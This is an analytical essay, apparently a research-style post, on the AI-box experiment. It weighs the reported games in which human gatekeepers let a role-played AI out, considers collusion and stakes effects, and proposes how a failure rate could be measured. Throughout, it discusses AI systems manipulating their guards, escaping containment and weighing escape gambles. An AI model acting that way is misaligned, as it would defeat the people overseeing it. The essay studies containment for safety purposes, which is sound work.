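A gatekeeper may also have misread the rules. The AI player supplies the results of any test. Another commenter under the essay took this to mean that the AI player could hand over proofs of its own safety that the gatekeeper would have to accept, and so thought they could be persuaded to release it. Alexei similarly worried that a gatekeeper who didn't know that the protocol still allows a refusal might give in out of a sense of obligation. The public would then see an ordinary release.

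Finally, the players may have colluded, or the game may never have taken place.

### How wrong labels distort the rate

Let g be the chance that a game without a genuine release enters the record as a release, and h the chance that a genuine release enters it as a hold. If the true rate is p, the recorded rate is

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)g

Suppose g is 20% and h is zero. A true rate of 5% becomes a recorded rate of 24%, and about four in five of the recorded releases are false. A true rate of 80% becomes only 84%. False releases distort the recorded rate most when genuine ones are rare, as sceptics think they are.

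The other kind of error is probably less common, because a game counts as a release only if the gatekeeper declares one. Under the rules, a gatekeeper who is privately persuaded but keeps quiet to save money has still kept the AI in.

With so few games, one wrong label matters a lot. If one of the three gatekeepers who released Yudkowsky was really conceding to help his cause, his success rate drops from 60% to 40%. Khoth's game was misremembered as an AI win, but the error was easy to correct because the log was public.

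### The charge of collusion

Readers suspected early on that the games were fake. Yudkowsky quotes someone on the Something Awful forums who thought that either "the tests are faked" or Yudkowsky was an evil genius. On the forum thread that Byzantine Laser started, a poster called gambler1650, writing "as a scientist", strongly doubted that the games were authentic. The poster noted that the only witnesses were the two players, who could have agreed to pretend or even been one person with two accounts. The poster also found it odd that nobody who had released the AI had ever let slip what happened.

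Arenamontanus answered that he knew some of the people involved and found it hard to believe Yudkowsky would make it up. He conceded that the sceptic would now have to judge his credibility instead. He agreed that someone should run the experiment properly and that the secrecy "obviously should go", perhaps with redactions where the AI player had used sensitive blackmail.

The two-account theory is implausible because McFadzean was, according to Yudkowsky, better known in the community than the first gatekeeper, and Shulman has written about his own game. A pact between real people is harder to exclude. The best evidence against one is that Yudkowsky lost his last two games, which were apparently played for large sums. If he had been arranging his wins, it is hard to see why he would have accepted games he could not arrange or disclosed losses readers hadn't known about.

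This evidence is weaker against a pact in the first two games. A friend might fake a release for $10, and a stranger with thousands of dollars at risk would not, so the two losses would also be likely if only the low-stakes games were faked. But Shulman released the AI in one of the games played for larger stakes, and he still supports some kinds of boxing, so he is an unlikely partner in a campaign against it. The losses don't rule out a sincere gatekeeper who decided, during a low-stakes game, that a release would be good publicity.

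Tuxedage expected the same suspicion and argued against it. He and SoundLogic had been strangers, SoundLogic had never lost as gatekeeper, and losing cost SoundLogic $40. The money went to MIRI so that Tuxedage could not secretly return it. These precautions are reasonable, but the donation is a weak one if SoundLogic would gladly have given MIRI $40 anyway. One commenter argued that, now that several people had won as the AI, the suspicion required a conspiracy of people "willing to lie a lot". A sceptic replied that no conspiracy was needed if Yudkowsky had cheated and SoundLogic was just a bad gatekeeper. Such a sceptic can explain each release separately, so more unexplained releases may never convince them.

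### Outside readers

Tuxedage also let other people read some of his logs. MixedNuts read the log of the game against SoundLogic and confirmed the result and that Tuxedage had followed the rules. Alexei did the same for the game Tuxedage lost to the anonymous gatekeeper. Tuxedage said he had asked for this because the gatekeeper's anonymity might raise doubts. Both readers had beaten Tuxedage themselves and had no obvious reason to flatter him, but they belonged to the same online circle as Tuxedage, and he described MixedNuts as only a "sorta independent authority".

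An outsider who reads a game's log can tell whether the conversation took place, whether the AI player offered a bribe during it, and whether the gatekeeper released the AI knowingly. The log won't show a payment the players arranged elsewhere, and it may not show why the gatekeeper gave in. A commenter on the account of Ra's game proposed that a trusted third party read each log and publish the answers to a few set questions, such as whether the AI player bribed the gatekeeper and whether the gatekeeper gave in to spread the word about AI safety. This would sort most releases into the right category without making a private conversation public. Tuxedage offered to show Yudkowsky his log in return for Yudkowsky's, but they don't seem to have made the exchange.

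Only two of the nine individually listed releases are known to have had any outside check: SoundLogic's, through MixedNuts, and Tarwedge's, through the log that pinkgothic published. If the other seven games were actually holds, the release rate is two in 20 games, or 10%. If those seven games never happened, it is two in 13, or 15%.

Both calculations count the AI's wins only when there is a log, but count its losses on the players' word alone, so the reader introduces another form of selective reporting. If losses also need a log, only Khoth's game, the anonymous gatekeeper's game and MixedNuts's second game, whose log Tuxedage read, remain. The AI then won two of five checked games, or 40%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 5% to 85%.

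### Which logs are public

Even the checked games aren't a fair sample, because players are more willing to publish holds than releases. Tuxedage recalled four or five public logs of holds. If none of these are among the five checked games, adding them lowers the share of releases to 20–22%. The only public log of a release in the list is pinkgothic's.

Both players have more reason to keep a log secret when the AI player wins. The gatekeeper who gave in may have revealed something personal, and the AI player may want to use the arguments again. If the AI player loses, they may have no further use for the arguments, and a gatekeeper who refused for two hours has little to be ashamed of.

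A reader of only the public logs would conclude that AI players almost never get out, while a reader of only the best-known announcements might think they usually do. Readers also can't tell from the public logs how many releases are concessions, misunderstandings or fakes. Estimating g requires the logs of games recorded as releases, but players are least willing to publish those.

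## Do low stakes and knowing it is a game change the outcome?

Carl Shulman released the AI in one of Yudkowsky's high-stakes games. He later told Yudkowsky in a LessWrong comment that he had gone in intending to be indifferent to the money, because he wanted to see the methods. He thinks Yudkowsky couldn't win against anyone with a meaningful motive outside the story, whether money or status. He also thinks that beating him made Yudkowsky overconfident enough to accept the next two challenges, which Yudkowsky lost.

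Shulman said he would bet against Yudkowsky in any further high-stakes game with a random opponent, including one who only wanted to boast online about winning. He made an exception for gatekeepers who had already put the money in escrow, presumably because they would think of it as spent. Yudkowsky thought he would have a decent chance against a gatekeeper who believed they could contain a superhuman AI, if somebody offered him enough to play again. But he agreed that high-stakes games were harder, and he expected people who had not proposed the bet themselves to be even less willing to lose the money.

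If Shulman is right, a failure rate measured in $10 games says little about a guard who has something to lose.

### The five games by stakes and by motive

Yudkowsky's five games can be sorted by the cash at stake or, as Shulman prefers, by how much the gatekeeper cared about it.

| Sorted by | Weak outside reason to refuse | Strong outside reason to refuse | Fisher's exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at stake | 2 releases in 2 games | 1 release in 3 games | 0.40 |
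| Motive, counting Shulman as indifferent | 3 releases in 3 games | 0 releases in 2 games | 0.10 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the stakes made no difference. Three releases can fall among five games in ten ways. Both low-stakes games end in release in three of those ways, and neither does in one, which is even less likely, so the p-value is 4/10. When the games are sorted by motive, only one of the ten ways puts all three releases in one group and both holds in the other, so p is 1/10.

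Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. Five games with three releases can't meet that threshold, since even a perfect split gives 0.10. Meeting it would take at least seven games. For example, a perfect split of four releases and three holds gives 1/35, or about 0.03.

The 0.10 also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because Shulman sorted the games after he knew the results. He can report his own intentions, but he only suspected that Wallace and D. Alex cared more about the money than he did. If Wallace had released the AI, Shulman could easily have decided that Wallace was indifferent to the money too.

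Other explanations fit the same split among the five gatekeepers equally well. One is the claim that Yudkowsky beat followers and lost to outsiders. Another is that the two gatekeepers who held out played last, and Yudkowsky may have faced better opponents as the game became known. Lack of effort is a less likely explanation. He writes in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he made a desperate effort and that losing wrecked him for that day and the next.

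Games by other people offer some support for Shulman. Nine of the individually listed games have known cash stakes, counting pinkgothic's, which had none. All four with less than $100 at stake ended in release, compared with one of the five with hundreds or thousands of dollars at stake. Two of the four high-stakes holds are the games Tuxedage lost to Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.048 for this split, just under the usual threshold, but the result depends on which games are included. If the game that lessdazed and Normal_Anomaly played for karma points counts as a tenth, low-stakes game, the p-value rises to 0.21. The test also assumes the games are independent, although two people between them played the AI in eight of the nine. Casual games that end in a hold are also probably the least likely to be reported.

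### What the gatekeeper has to lose

A gatekeeper who knows the AI isn't real can release it without hurting anyone, and loses only the bet and some pride. Releasing it may also make the conversation more interesting, so releases should be more common in games than in reality. One LessWrong reader inferred from the five results that people become mostly immune to Yudkowsky once they feel a bit of real fear.

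The same knowledge also protects the gatekeeper. The AI player can promise to cure a sick relative or threaten torture, but the gatekeeper knows that no relative will recover and that closing the chat window ends the threat. A forum poster whom Yudkowsky quotes in *Shut up and do the impossible!* couldn't see how anybody would say yes with no AI at the other end and $10 at stake. Shulman himself called high stakes "a two-edged sword", because in a real case both the rewards and the penalties for releasing the AI would be real.

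Another commenter told Shulman that he should have acted as if the stakes were enormous, since his character was guarding a dangerous AI. The reply was that an outside bet distorts the game, because a gatekeeper's character might come to believe that releasing the AI is best for the world of the story, but the player would still lose money by releasing it. On this view, the game is most realistic with no outside stakes, provided the gatekeeper can really pretend to be in the situation.

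A simple model shows when that is true. Let V be the net benefit, in dollars, that the gatekeeper believes a release would bring within the story. Let α be the weight they give to imaginary benefits compared with real ones, c the cash they lose by releasing the AI, and k whatever they gain from a release as a player, such as an end to a tiring conversation. The gatekeeper releases the AI when

αV + k > c

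For a real guard, α is 1, V already includes any real punishment or reward, and k and c drop out, so the guard releases the AI when V is positive. The commenter is right about a player with no bet and no private reason for ending the game, who does the same however small α is, as long as it isn't zero.

Suppose that α is 1/1,000, an invented figure, and k is zero. With $10 at stake, the gatekeeper must believe that the release is worth more than $10,000 before agreeing to it. With $5,000 at stake, the threshold rises to $5 million. A gatekeeper who valued the release at $1 million would therefore let the AI out in the first game but not in the second, while holding the same opinion in both about what a real guard should do.

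A private reason to release the AI works in the opposite direction. If ending the conversation is worth $50 to a gatekeeper in the $10 game, they will release the AI even if they think this does up to $40,000 of harm in the story. Trivial motives can therefore decide the game when the bet is small. When the bet is large, a gatekeeper who has been persuaded may still refuse to release the AI to avoid losing the money, so the outcome can hide the persuasion.

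The model assumes that V is the same in the game as in reality, which is doubtful. As another commenter pointed out, a gatekeeper in the game has no reason to believe the AI's promises or threats. A real AI might be able to prove that it could carry them out, and a real gatekeeper would have far more reason to worry about being wrong.

### Real and imagined incentives

Economists and psychologists have often compared people's choices when the consequences are imaginary and when they are real. These experiments give some idea of how large α might be and whether it is the same for rewards and penalties, though none of them involved a gatekeeper.

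The largest body of work concerns hypothetical bias, people's tendency to say they would pay more for something than they actually pay. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, covers 83 comparisons from 28 studies that asked for real and hypothetical payments in the same way. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, but the mean was 2.60 because a few ratios were very large, including one of 25. The bias grew with the amount. According to the paper's model, people who say they would pay $10 would actually pay about that much, while people who say $32.50 would pay about half of what they say.

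Later reviews also find overstatement. Kanya et al. (2019) report a pooled ratio of 1.79, with wide variation between studies, and *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, puts it at about two. People apparently agree to sacrifices more readily when the sacrifices are hypothetical. A gatekeeper who agrees in a game to risk prison to free a suffering AI is making a hypothetical sacrifice, so the bias should produce too many releases. But a ratio of payments can't be converted into a ratio of failure rates, and most of these studies were about buying goods or paying for public ones.

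Experiments on risk are closer to the gatekeeper's problem. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) had people choose between a safer and a riskier lottery in a series of pairs, and noted where they switched to the riskier one. With payoffs of a few dollars, most people were somewhat cautious. Multiplying hypothetical payoffs by 20, 50 or 90 made little difference, but multiplying real payoffs by the same factors made people much more cautious. Most participants had faced the large hypothetical payoffs before the large real ones, so the order might have contributed. Holt and Laury later repeated the comparison without this order problem, and large real payoffs still made people more cautious.

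This suggests that real guards would refuse more often than players do if they see releasing the AI as the gamble, and less often if they have come to see confinement as the gamble, for example because the AI says it can stop an epidemic that will otherwise kill millions.

Real temptations are also stronger than hypothetical ones. *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024) offered people small bonuses, such as 5 or 20 cents, to share their data. It asked those who refused whether they would agree for the next higher bonus, and compared their answers with what people did when actually offered that bonus. Raising the bonus persuaded more people when the money was real. A bribe that exists only in the story should likewise be weaker than one an AI could actually pay.

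Hypothetical choices can be a good guide to real ones. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) found no significant difference between real and hypothetical money in how patiently people chose between sooner and later payments, or in how much their answers varied. But waiting for money involves no victim, no rule to break and little emotion, so it is less like the gatekeeper's choice than the lotteries are.

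### Duty against temptation

The experiment most like a gatekeeper's dilemma found a very large difference between what people did with real money at stake and what others said they would do. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave each of 20 participants a real £20 note. Over 20 rounds, they could spend up to £1 a round to reduce or prevent a painful electric shock to another person. The money they kept could be multiplied by up to ten at the end, for a maximum of £200. They watched the shocks on a recorded video that they believed was live. Another 26 people read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

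The people who only imagined the choice kept an average of £1.53, and 7% of them kept any money. Those with real money kept an average of £12.52, and all of them kept something. A separate group of 88 people had predicted how the two versions would compare, and 74% wrongly expected people to protect the other person more when the shocks were real.

The gatekeeper must keep the AI in, and a real AI would tempt them with a real reward. On this evidence, a person who easily refuses an imaginary fortune may find a real one much harder to refuse. Gatekeepers who put their chance of losing at 1% or 2% before the game also made the sort of prediction that failed here.

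But an AI-box game gives people more context than a paragraph on a questionnaire. In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues added more and more context to the imagined version, and the answers moved towards what people did for real. A gatekeeper who has argued with a live opponent for two hours is probably closer to a real guard than someone answering a survey. The comparison between real and imagined choices is also imperfect, because the real group had signed up for what they thought was a study of economic decisions, which may have made keeping the money seem more acceptable.

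*The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* suggests emotion as one reason for such gaps. People in its first study imagined a small game show, and when the second study staged it, judgements about whether a player should press a button reversed. People in the real situation may have been in a "hot" emotional state that those imagining it, in a "cold" state, couldn't foresee. AI-box games can also be hot, as the exhaustion and distress of several players shows, though feelings about the opponent are real in a way that feelings about an imaginary AI's promises are not.

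### People who know it is a test

Knowing that they are in an experiment can change how people behave, even when no money is involved. The psychologist Martin Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues participants use to infer what an experimenter wants. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962), he described giving people 2,000 sheets of random numbers to add up, taking away their watches and telling them to keep working until he returned. He expected them to stop, but after five and a half hours the experimenter gave up first. He then told people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next, and they kept going for hours. They assumed that the task had some purpose, such as testing endurance.

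Orne and Frederick Evans (1965) showed that people will also do things that look dangerous. They asked participants to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid and throw the acid at an assistant. Five of six hypnotised people did all three, as did all six people pretending to be hypnotised. The experimenters had made the tasks safe, and participants said afterwards that they had trusted them to do so, while a gatekeeper needs even less trust to release an imaginary AI.

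Demand effects could push an AI-box game either way. The rules tell the gatekeeper to keep the AI in, so a cooperative player should refuse to release it. But a gatekeeper who admires the AI player, or knows the game is meant to show that people can be persuaded, may sense that a release would be more welcome. FeldmanHall and colleagues reduced this problem by hiding the purpose of their experiment and excluding four people who seriously doubted that the set-up was real. The 15 participants who believed in the set-up most strongly still kept an average of £11.75. An AI player can't hide the game's purpose in this way, because both players agree to the rules before the conversation starts.

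Experiments on people who don't know they are being tested avoid the problem. Charles Hofling and colleagues (1966) had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 hospital nurses and order 20 milligrams of a drug whose label gave 10 as the maximum daily dose. Hospital rules forbade such orders by telephone. Twenty-one nurses set out to give the drug, which was really a placebo, and an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, ten said they would have refused.

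Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson (1977) ran a similar experiment in which the nurses knew the drug and could speak to colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. The two results differ so much that there can't be a single correction for knowing it is a test. They suggest that ordinary working conditions, such as being able to ask someone else, can matter more than whether the situation is real. The 2002 protocol doesn't allow participants to consult others.

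The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent made a request to an open-source maintainer who had not agreed to play any game. The maintainer refused, but this is a single case.

### Why prisoners rarely talk their way out

Unlike the games, prisons seem to have real guards with real duties and prisoners who badly want to leave. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* questions the game results on the basis of this comparison.

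A commenter under the essay objected that prison guards and prisoners face very different incentives from an AI and its gatekeeper. Most prisoners have little to offer or threaten, and a guard who lets one go will almost certainly be found out. A prisoner who escapes also has to hide for life. An AI might have far more to offer and might not need to hide. Another commenter replied that someone who released a real AI could also face arrest and public disgrace, and that the game doesn't ask players to simulate that fear. Both points seem right. A real gatekeeper would risk punishment as a prison guard does, which a player doesn't, but the AI could offer bribes that most prisoners can't.

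Prisons also don't depend on one person. Byzantine Laser argued on their forum thread that a guard who wants to help a prisoner still has to get past colleagues at the front door, who have less contact with that prisoner and less reason to help. Knowing this, the first guard is less likely to try. If each of three guards had a 30% chance of giving way and they decided independently, all three would give way 2.7% of the time. If the same argument worked on all of them or none, the figure would still be 30%. A prison's advantage therefore depends on guards being persuaded by different arguments, or on some never talking to the prisoner.

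Another poster on the thread, Decivre, suggested the simplest version of this, which is that the person who talks to an AI shouldn't be able to release it. Psychologists and therapists talk to prisoners but don't carry the keys to their cells. The AI-box game is designed to give both jobs to the same person. A low rate of releases in prisons may mainly show that separating the jobs works, not that individual guards are hard to persuade.

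A parole board is a closer match for the gatekeeper in one respect, because its members listen to a prisoner and then decide whether to release them. King Shere, also on the thread, thought parole boards showed how easily an unreformed criminal can win people over, though he was relying on media portrayals of the boards. But releasing people is part of a parole board's job, so its release rate would be a failure rate only if every prisoner were known to be dangerous.

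Nobody in these discussions says how often prisoners try to persuade guards to release them, so "rarely" can't be converted into a rate per attempt. Even a very low rate per conversation could matter over a career. If a guard had 1,000 such conversations a year, each with an independent one in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one release in ten years would be 63%. Real guards presumably give way much less often, but the example shows why a rate per two-hour game can't be compared directly with a rate per guard.

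A prisoner also has to physically leave the building, but Arenamontanus pointed out on the same thread that an AI could get free if someone ran a program for it on a computer with an internet connection.

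## What do the recorded releases establish, if not a rate?

If even one of the recorded releases is genuine, then somebody who meant to keep the AI in the box changed their mind after a few hours of conversation with another human. A single example is enough to show that this can happen. Supporting a claim about frequency, such as "gatekeepers give way about half the time", would take a fair sample of gatekeepers and a full count of the games in which they kept the AI in the box, and the records provide neither.

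The existence claim is that the failure rate F(g, a, r, t, s) is above zero for at least one combination of gatekeeper, AI player, rules, length and stakes. A frequency claim gives the average of F over some group of gatekeepers.

Yudkowsky still uses the game to argue that a release can happen. In a footnote to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote, he cites a single game to show that an AI could manipulate its gatekeeper. He describes the bet as the gatekeeper's $20 against his own $0, but under the 2002 terms he would have paid $20 if the AI had stayed in. The discrepancy doesn't affect whether a release can happen, but it would matter to anyone estimating a rate for a given level of stakes.

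The existence claim also remains likely even if the reports are quite doubtful. Garret objected that when the only evidence of a win is the gatekeeper's word, the two players may have conspired. But the nine individually listed releases outside Corwin's series come from five different AI players. If each of the five had an independent 50% chance of having no genuine release, the chance that all nine are false would be one in 32, or about 3%. The same doubt would halve the expected failure rate if the false releases were really holds.

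Prisoners rarely talk their way out, which *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* contrasts with a rate of one half. This rarity doesn't affect the existence claim either, since we would expect it if only a few people sometimes gave way.

### Whose claims did the releases refute?

"Nobody could persuade me" is a claim about one gatekeeper and every possible AI player, so only a release by that gatekeeper refutes it. According to *Shut up and do the impossible!*, McFadzean told Yudkowsky that the first gatekeeper's release "doesn't constitute a proof", and that he was still convinced nothing could persuade him. He added that he couldn't imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say that would work. He then refuted his own claim by letting Yudkowsky out.

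Russell's view was milder. He found it hard to imagine any words that would make him go against something he had strongly resolved beforehand, and Arepo reports that he thought a release unlikely. When an event that someone called unlikely happens, it surprises them but doesn't prove them wrong.

Among the later gatekeepers, Tarwedge put the chance of a release at 0%, which he refuted by releasing the AI himself. Ra's gatekeeper had thought it impossible to lose to someone of roughly equal ability, but already believed that a superintelligence would get out. The release refuted the first belief and left the second unchanged. SoundLogic had allowed for a small chance of losing, and Shulman was playing out of curiosity. It is unclear what the other three individually listed gatekeepers who released the AI, or Corwin's, believed beforehand.

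For people who have never played, the releases are evidence only by analogy. Yudkowsky argues in the same essay that when people can't think of an argument that would convince them, they just haven't found one yet. McFadzean's game supports this. But Alexei couldn't imagine a persuasive argument either, and he kept the AI in, so it doesn't follow that such an argument exists for everyone.

### What five games rule out

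Yudkowsky's three releases in five games show more than that a gatekeeper can release the AI. Suppose the reports are accurate and each game had the same chance of release, p. The table shows how probable his results would be for different values of p. The last column divides the probability of exactly three releases at p = 50% by its probability at that row's rate.

| Chance of release per game | At least one release in five | Exactly three in five | How strongly the record favours 50% over this rate |
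|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.001% | 32,000 to 1 |
| 5% | 23% | 0.11% | 280 to 1 |
| 10% | 41% | 0.81% | 39 to 1 |
| 20% | 67% | 5.1% | 6 to 1 |
| 50% | 97% | 31% | — |
| 80% | 99.97% | 20% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 0.10% | 320 to 1 |

If the chance of release were 1% per game, about one in 20 sets of five games would contain at least one release, and about one in 100,000 would contain exactly three. Knowing only that Yudkowsky won at least once favours a 50% rate over a 1% rate by about 20 to one, while the full record of three wins in five games favours it by about 32,000 to one. The count is therefore strong evidence against a very low rate in these games, but it hardly distinguishes 50% from 80%.

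The gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's last two games kept the AI in the box, which counts against very high failure rates. Shulman argued on LessWrong that these losses show Yudkowsky had no "persuasive superpower", because Yudkowsky evidently expected to win. He added that Yudkowsky can't have an argument against boxing that convinces everyone, since Shulman himself let the AI out and still supports some boxing.

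The figure of 32,000 to one depends heavily on trusting the reports. Suppose the true rate is 1%, but there is a 1% chance that the players staged the results. Suppose also that staged results would match this record 31% of the time. The record would then have a probability of about 0.3%, nearly all of it from staging, and the evidence for a 50% rate over a 1% rate would fall to about 100 to one.

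The comparison also applies only to the people who played Yudkowsky, under the conditions of those games. There could be 200 people in the world who would let him out 60% of the time, while nobody else ever would. If all five of his opponents came from those 200, the results would be just as likely as if everyone had a 60% chance of letting him out.

### From a human persuader to a machine

None of these gatekeepers faced a real AI, so applying the results to one requires a further inference. The gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* defended that inference in the comments. A gatekeeper in the game has to hold out for only two hours, while a real guard would have to do so as a full-time job. The AI player also isn't superintelligent and can escape only if the gatekeeper agrees. The gatekeeper argued that if AI players sometimes win despite these handicaps,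 that is at least weak evidence that a superintelligence could.

"Weak" seems right for this player, who was certain before the game that a superintelligence could get out and said that winning wouldn't have shown much either. Letting the AI out can't have raised that confidence much if keeping it in would hardly have lowered it.

Other people treat a human's success as a lower limit on a machine's:

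F(g, machine, r, t, s) ≥ F(g, human, r, t, s)

The idea is that a more capable persuader could send every message the human would have sent, and would change one only to improve it. But the inequality requires the same gatekeeper, rules, length and stakes on both sides, and guarding a real AI differs from the role-play in all four.

The stakes are the biggest problem, because Shulman let the AI out while trying to be indifferent to the money. If a release requires such indifference, a human's success rate against a guard who cares about the result may be close to zero. The machine's success rate against that guard would still be at least as high as the human's, but this would only give a lower bound near zero.

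The same words may also have a different effect when a machine sends them, as with an appeal to release the AI as a warning to the world. A machine may know less about its gatekeeper than a human player such as Ra, who lived with the gatekeeper. A commenter under Tuxedage's first report pointed out that a boxed AI couldn't research the person guarding it, because it would have only the information its captors chose to give it.

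The rules matter for a similar reason. Another LessWrong commenter objected that because the gatekeeper has to stay engaged, the AI player can be so abusive that the gatekeeper wants to leave, or can make many arguments that would take time or outside help to check. Neither tactic would free a real AI if the guard could walk away or ask a colleague.

Earlier in the exchange, this commenter's opponent had written that the game is only a reply to people who think no amount of social skill could get an AI out of a box, and that raising other differences from a real case changes the topic. This defends the existence claim well, but not the lower limit, which compares the game with a real case and so depends on the differences between them. The objector answered with a thought experiment in which a coin toss decides whether the AI gets out. One can see that a coin toss is a bad model of a real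 box without having any opinion about how secure real boxes are.

Yudkowsky's current case against boxing doesn't depend on the lower limit. If Anyone Builds It describes a hypothetical AI that can talk only to a woman called Alice, who follows its instructions to build new technology. Alice doesn't fully understand what she is building, so the AI can act on the world through her without asking her to open the box. If that is right, a useful AI could be dangerous even if every gatekeeper's failure rate were zero. The page also calls the old debate "quaint" because AI companies now connect their systems to the internet.

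### Does a 1% chance set a minimum for the total risk?

Some people think a small chance of release is enough reason to reject boxing. In a LessWrong exchange with Shulman, a commenter argued that it didn't matter whether Yudkowsky could win most of his games. The commenter's reasoning was that if an AI has even a 1% chance of talking its way out, security can never exceed 99%, because the AI might persuade the gatekeeper to disable every other safeguard.

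The argument becomes clearer if the risk from persuasion is a product of three probabilities:

risk = q × f × d

In this estimate, q is the chance that the AI tries to persuade the gatekeeper, f is the chance that the gatekeeper gives way if the AI tries, and d is the chance that the AI then gets out. The total risk is at least the product of the three, since the AI may have other ways to escape. The commenter gets a minimum of 1% by assuming that f is 1% and that q and d are both 1.

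If the gatekeeper can switch off every safeguard, d is 1. If some safeguard outside the gatekeeper's control would stop nine escapes in ten, d is 0.1 and the risk falls to 0.1%. Requiring several people to agree to a release might have a similar effect. When someone suggested this under Tuxedage's first report, another commenter doubted it would help against a superintelligence, comparing it to making "a five-inch fence half an inch higher" because a group is several copies of the same kind of brain.

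Shulman replied that other security measures could lower q by making an attempt less likely, just as a prisoner who faces death for a failed escape might not try one with a 1% chance of success. Developers might also design an AI that doesn't take such gambles when it faces punishment for failing or a reward for not trying.

In a simple model of when this would work, a failed attempt is worth 0 to the AI, a successful one is worth 1, and staying in the box without trying is worth u. An AI that maximises expected value will try if f is greater than u. To deter it, staying has to be worth more than 1% of what freedom is worth if f is 1%, and more than 60% if f is 60%. Deterrence is therefore much easier if the failure rate is low, and a few releases can't show whether it is.

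The other commenter answered that Shulman had only changed the problem, and that the new, lower risk would still be a minimum. The commenter added that people do attempt desperate escapes, such as a North Korean prison camp escapee whose chance of reaching South Korea alive may have been about 1%. An AI wouldn't have to love risk to do the same if the attempt was its best option. The exchange ended with a suggestion to try to make the 99% option "fairly good", which in the model means raising u.

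Lowering q reduces the risk without eliminating it, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on its size. Shulman's approach also works only if the AI cares about the punishment and believes it will get the reward. An AI that expects its developers to delete it anyway has little reason to stay contained.

The 1% is hypothetical, and none of the games shows whether a trained guard's chance of giving way is higher or lower. Like a prison guard's rate, that chance also has to be stated per conversation or over some period.

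Even a minimum well above zero would show only that boxing is not enough on its own. One LessWrong commenter wrote that boxes are non-viable only in the sense that locks, passwords and seatbelts are, and that an AI of unknown friendliness is hardly safer outside a box. Another thinks AI optimists heard that boxing wouldn't work and decided not to bother with it. That commenter wondered whether a strong push for boxing would have made companies slower to connect their language models to the internet, but admitted we cannot know.

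## How could a failure rate be measured properly?

Arenamontanus called for a proper experiment in a post on Byzantine Laser's forum thread. He hoped for a peer-reviewed paper, or at least a write-up that academics like him could cite "as anything but an anecdote", but he wasn't sure how to do the experiment well. He compared the game to the Turing test, which also leaves open what constraints to allow, such as time limits. He also expected trouble finding people to run the experiment, because many who worked on the ethics of AI had already convinced themselves and thought their time was better spent on other problems. He thought it might matter more than they supposed, since a surprising number of AI researchers didn't realise that AIs could be hard to control.

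Hal Finney proposed questioning gatekeepers in public beforehand, which would record what each one believed before playing. But the questioning might also change the result, because someone who has told an audience that they will never release the AI has a reputation to protect, which raises the outside stakes. A study could give every gatekeeper the same private questionnaire, then pick half at random for a public interview as well. Comparing the two halves would show whether a public commitment makes people harder to persuade.

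### Setting up the games

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers have to choose which failure rate to measure. They might measure how often people who have passed the screening an AI company would use for staff with access to a confined system let the AI out when facing experienced persuaders, in two-hour games with fixed rules and £100 at stake. Measuring any other rate requires a separate set of games. Arenamontanus wanted to know whether an AI could persuade a group of gatekeepers to release it, and Byzantine Laser guessed that the failure rate would fall sharply with several researchers on guard, especially three or more. A study could test that guess by assigning some AI players to face three gatekeepers at once.

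The researchers then open a public register and enter every game before it starts, with code numbers for the players, the planned length and the payment. Each entry has to end as a release, a hold or a withdrawal, so outsiders can see if a result is missing. The register deals with selective reporting, but people can still drop out. In the four experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5% of matched participants before the final measurement. In two of the experiments, people talking to humans dropped out more often than people talking to AI. Hackenburg's team checked that these losses couldn't explain the AI's lead.

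The researchers recruit gatekeepers by drawing names at random from a list of the chosen population and inviting those people to a paid conversation study. They don't advertise it as an AI-box game, so enthusiasts have no special reason to sign up. People can still refuse, especially once they read what the game involves, so the researchers should publish how many refused and how they differed from those who stayed.

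A computer would assign each gatekeeper at random to one of many AI players, so nobody could pick an easy opponent or avoid a stubborn one. Every gatekeeper would receive a wage, plus a bonus if the AI is still in the box at the end, and every AI player would receive a bonus for each release. Because stakes probably affect the outcome, the computer could also choose the gatekeeper's bonus at random, for example £10 or £1,000. This would show how money affects the outcome, which the old games can't show because the players chose their own stakes.

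Some gatekeepers should be in a control group that faces no persuasion. They get the same backstory, release button and bonus, but their partner talks only about a neutral subject. Any releases in this group come from boredom, curiosity or confusion. If 12% of gatekeepers release the AI when someone tries to persuade them and 4% do so in the control group, persuasion accounts for eight percentage points. The failure rate is still 12%, because a release counts as a failure whatever the reason for it.

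### Reading the logs

Judges who don't know the result should check each log for bribes, misunderstandings of the rules and talk of publicising AI risk. The researchers would have to remove the final decision from the log first. Judges would still suspect a release if a log were unusually short, so showing them passages of equal length may be safer.

Several hundred two-hour logs are a lot to read. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had a language model code their chat logs and a research assistant independently code 10% of them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. They dropped five items with a kappa below 0.60, then ran the model again on the remaining items. The two runs agreed well, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.91.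 A box study could use the same method, provided that a person also checks every release.

Publishing all the logs may be neither possible nor wise. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example conversations and the measures they had computed from the others. They withheld the remaining transcripts under a UK AI Security Institute policy, because the conversations often contain personal data and anyone could use transcripts labelled with their results to train more persuasive models. A box study could likewise publish its results and keep most of the conversations private.

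### Separating the players

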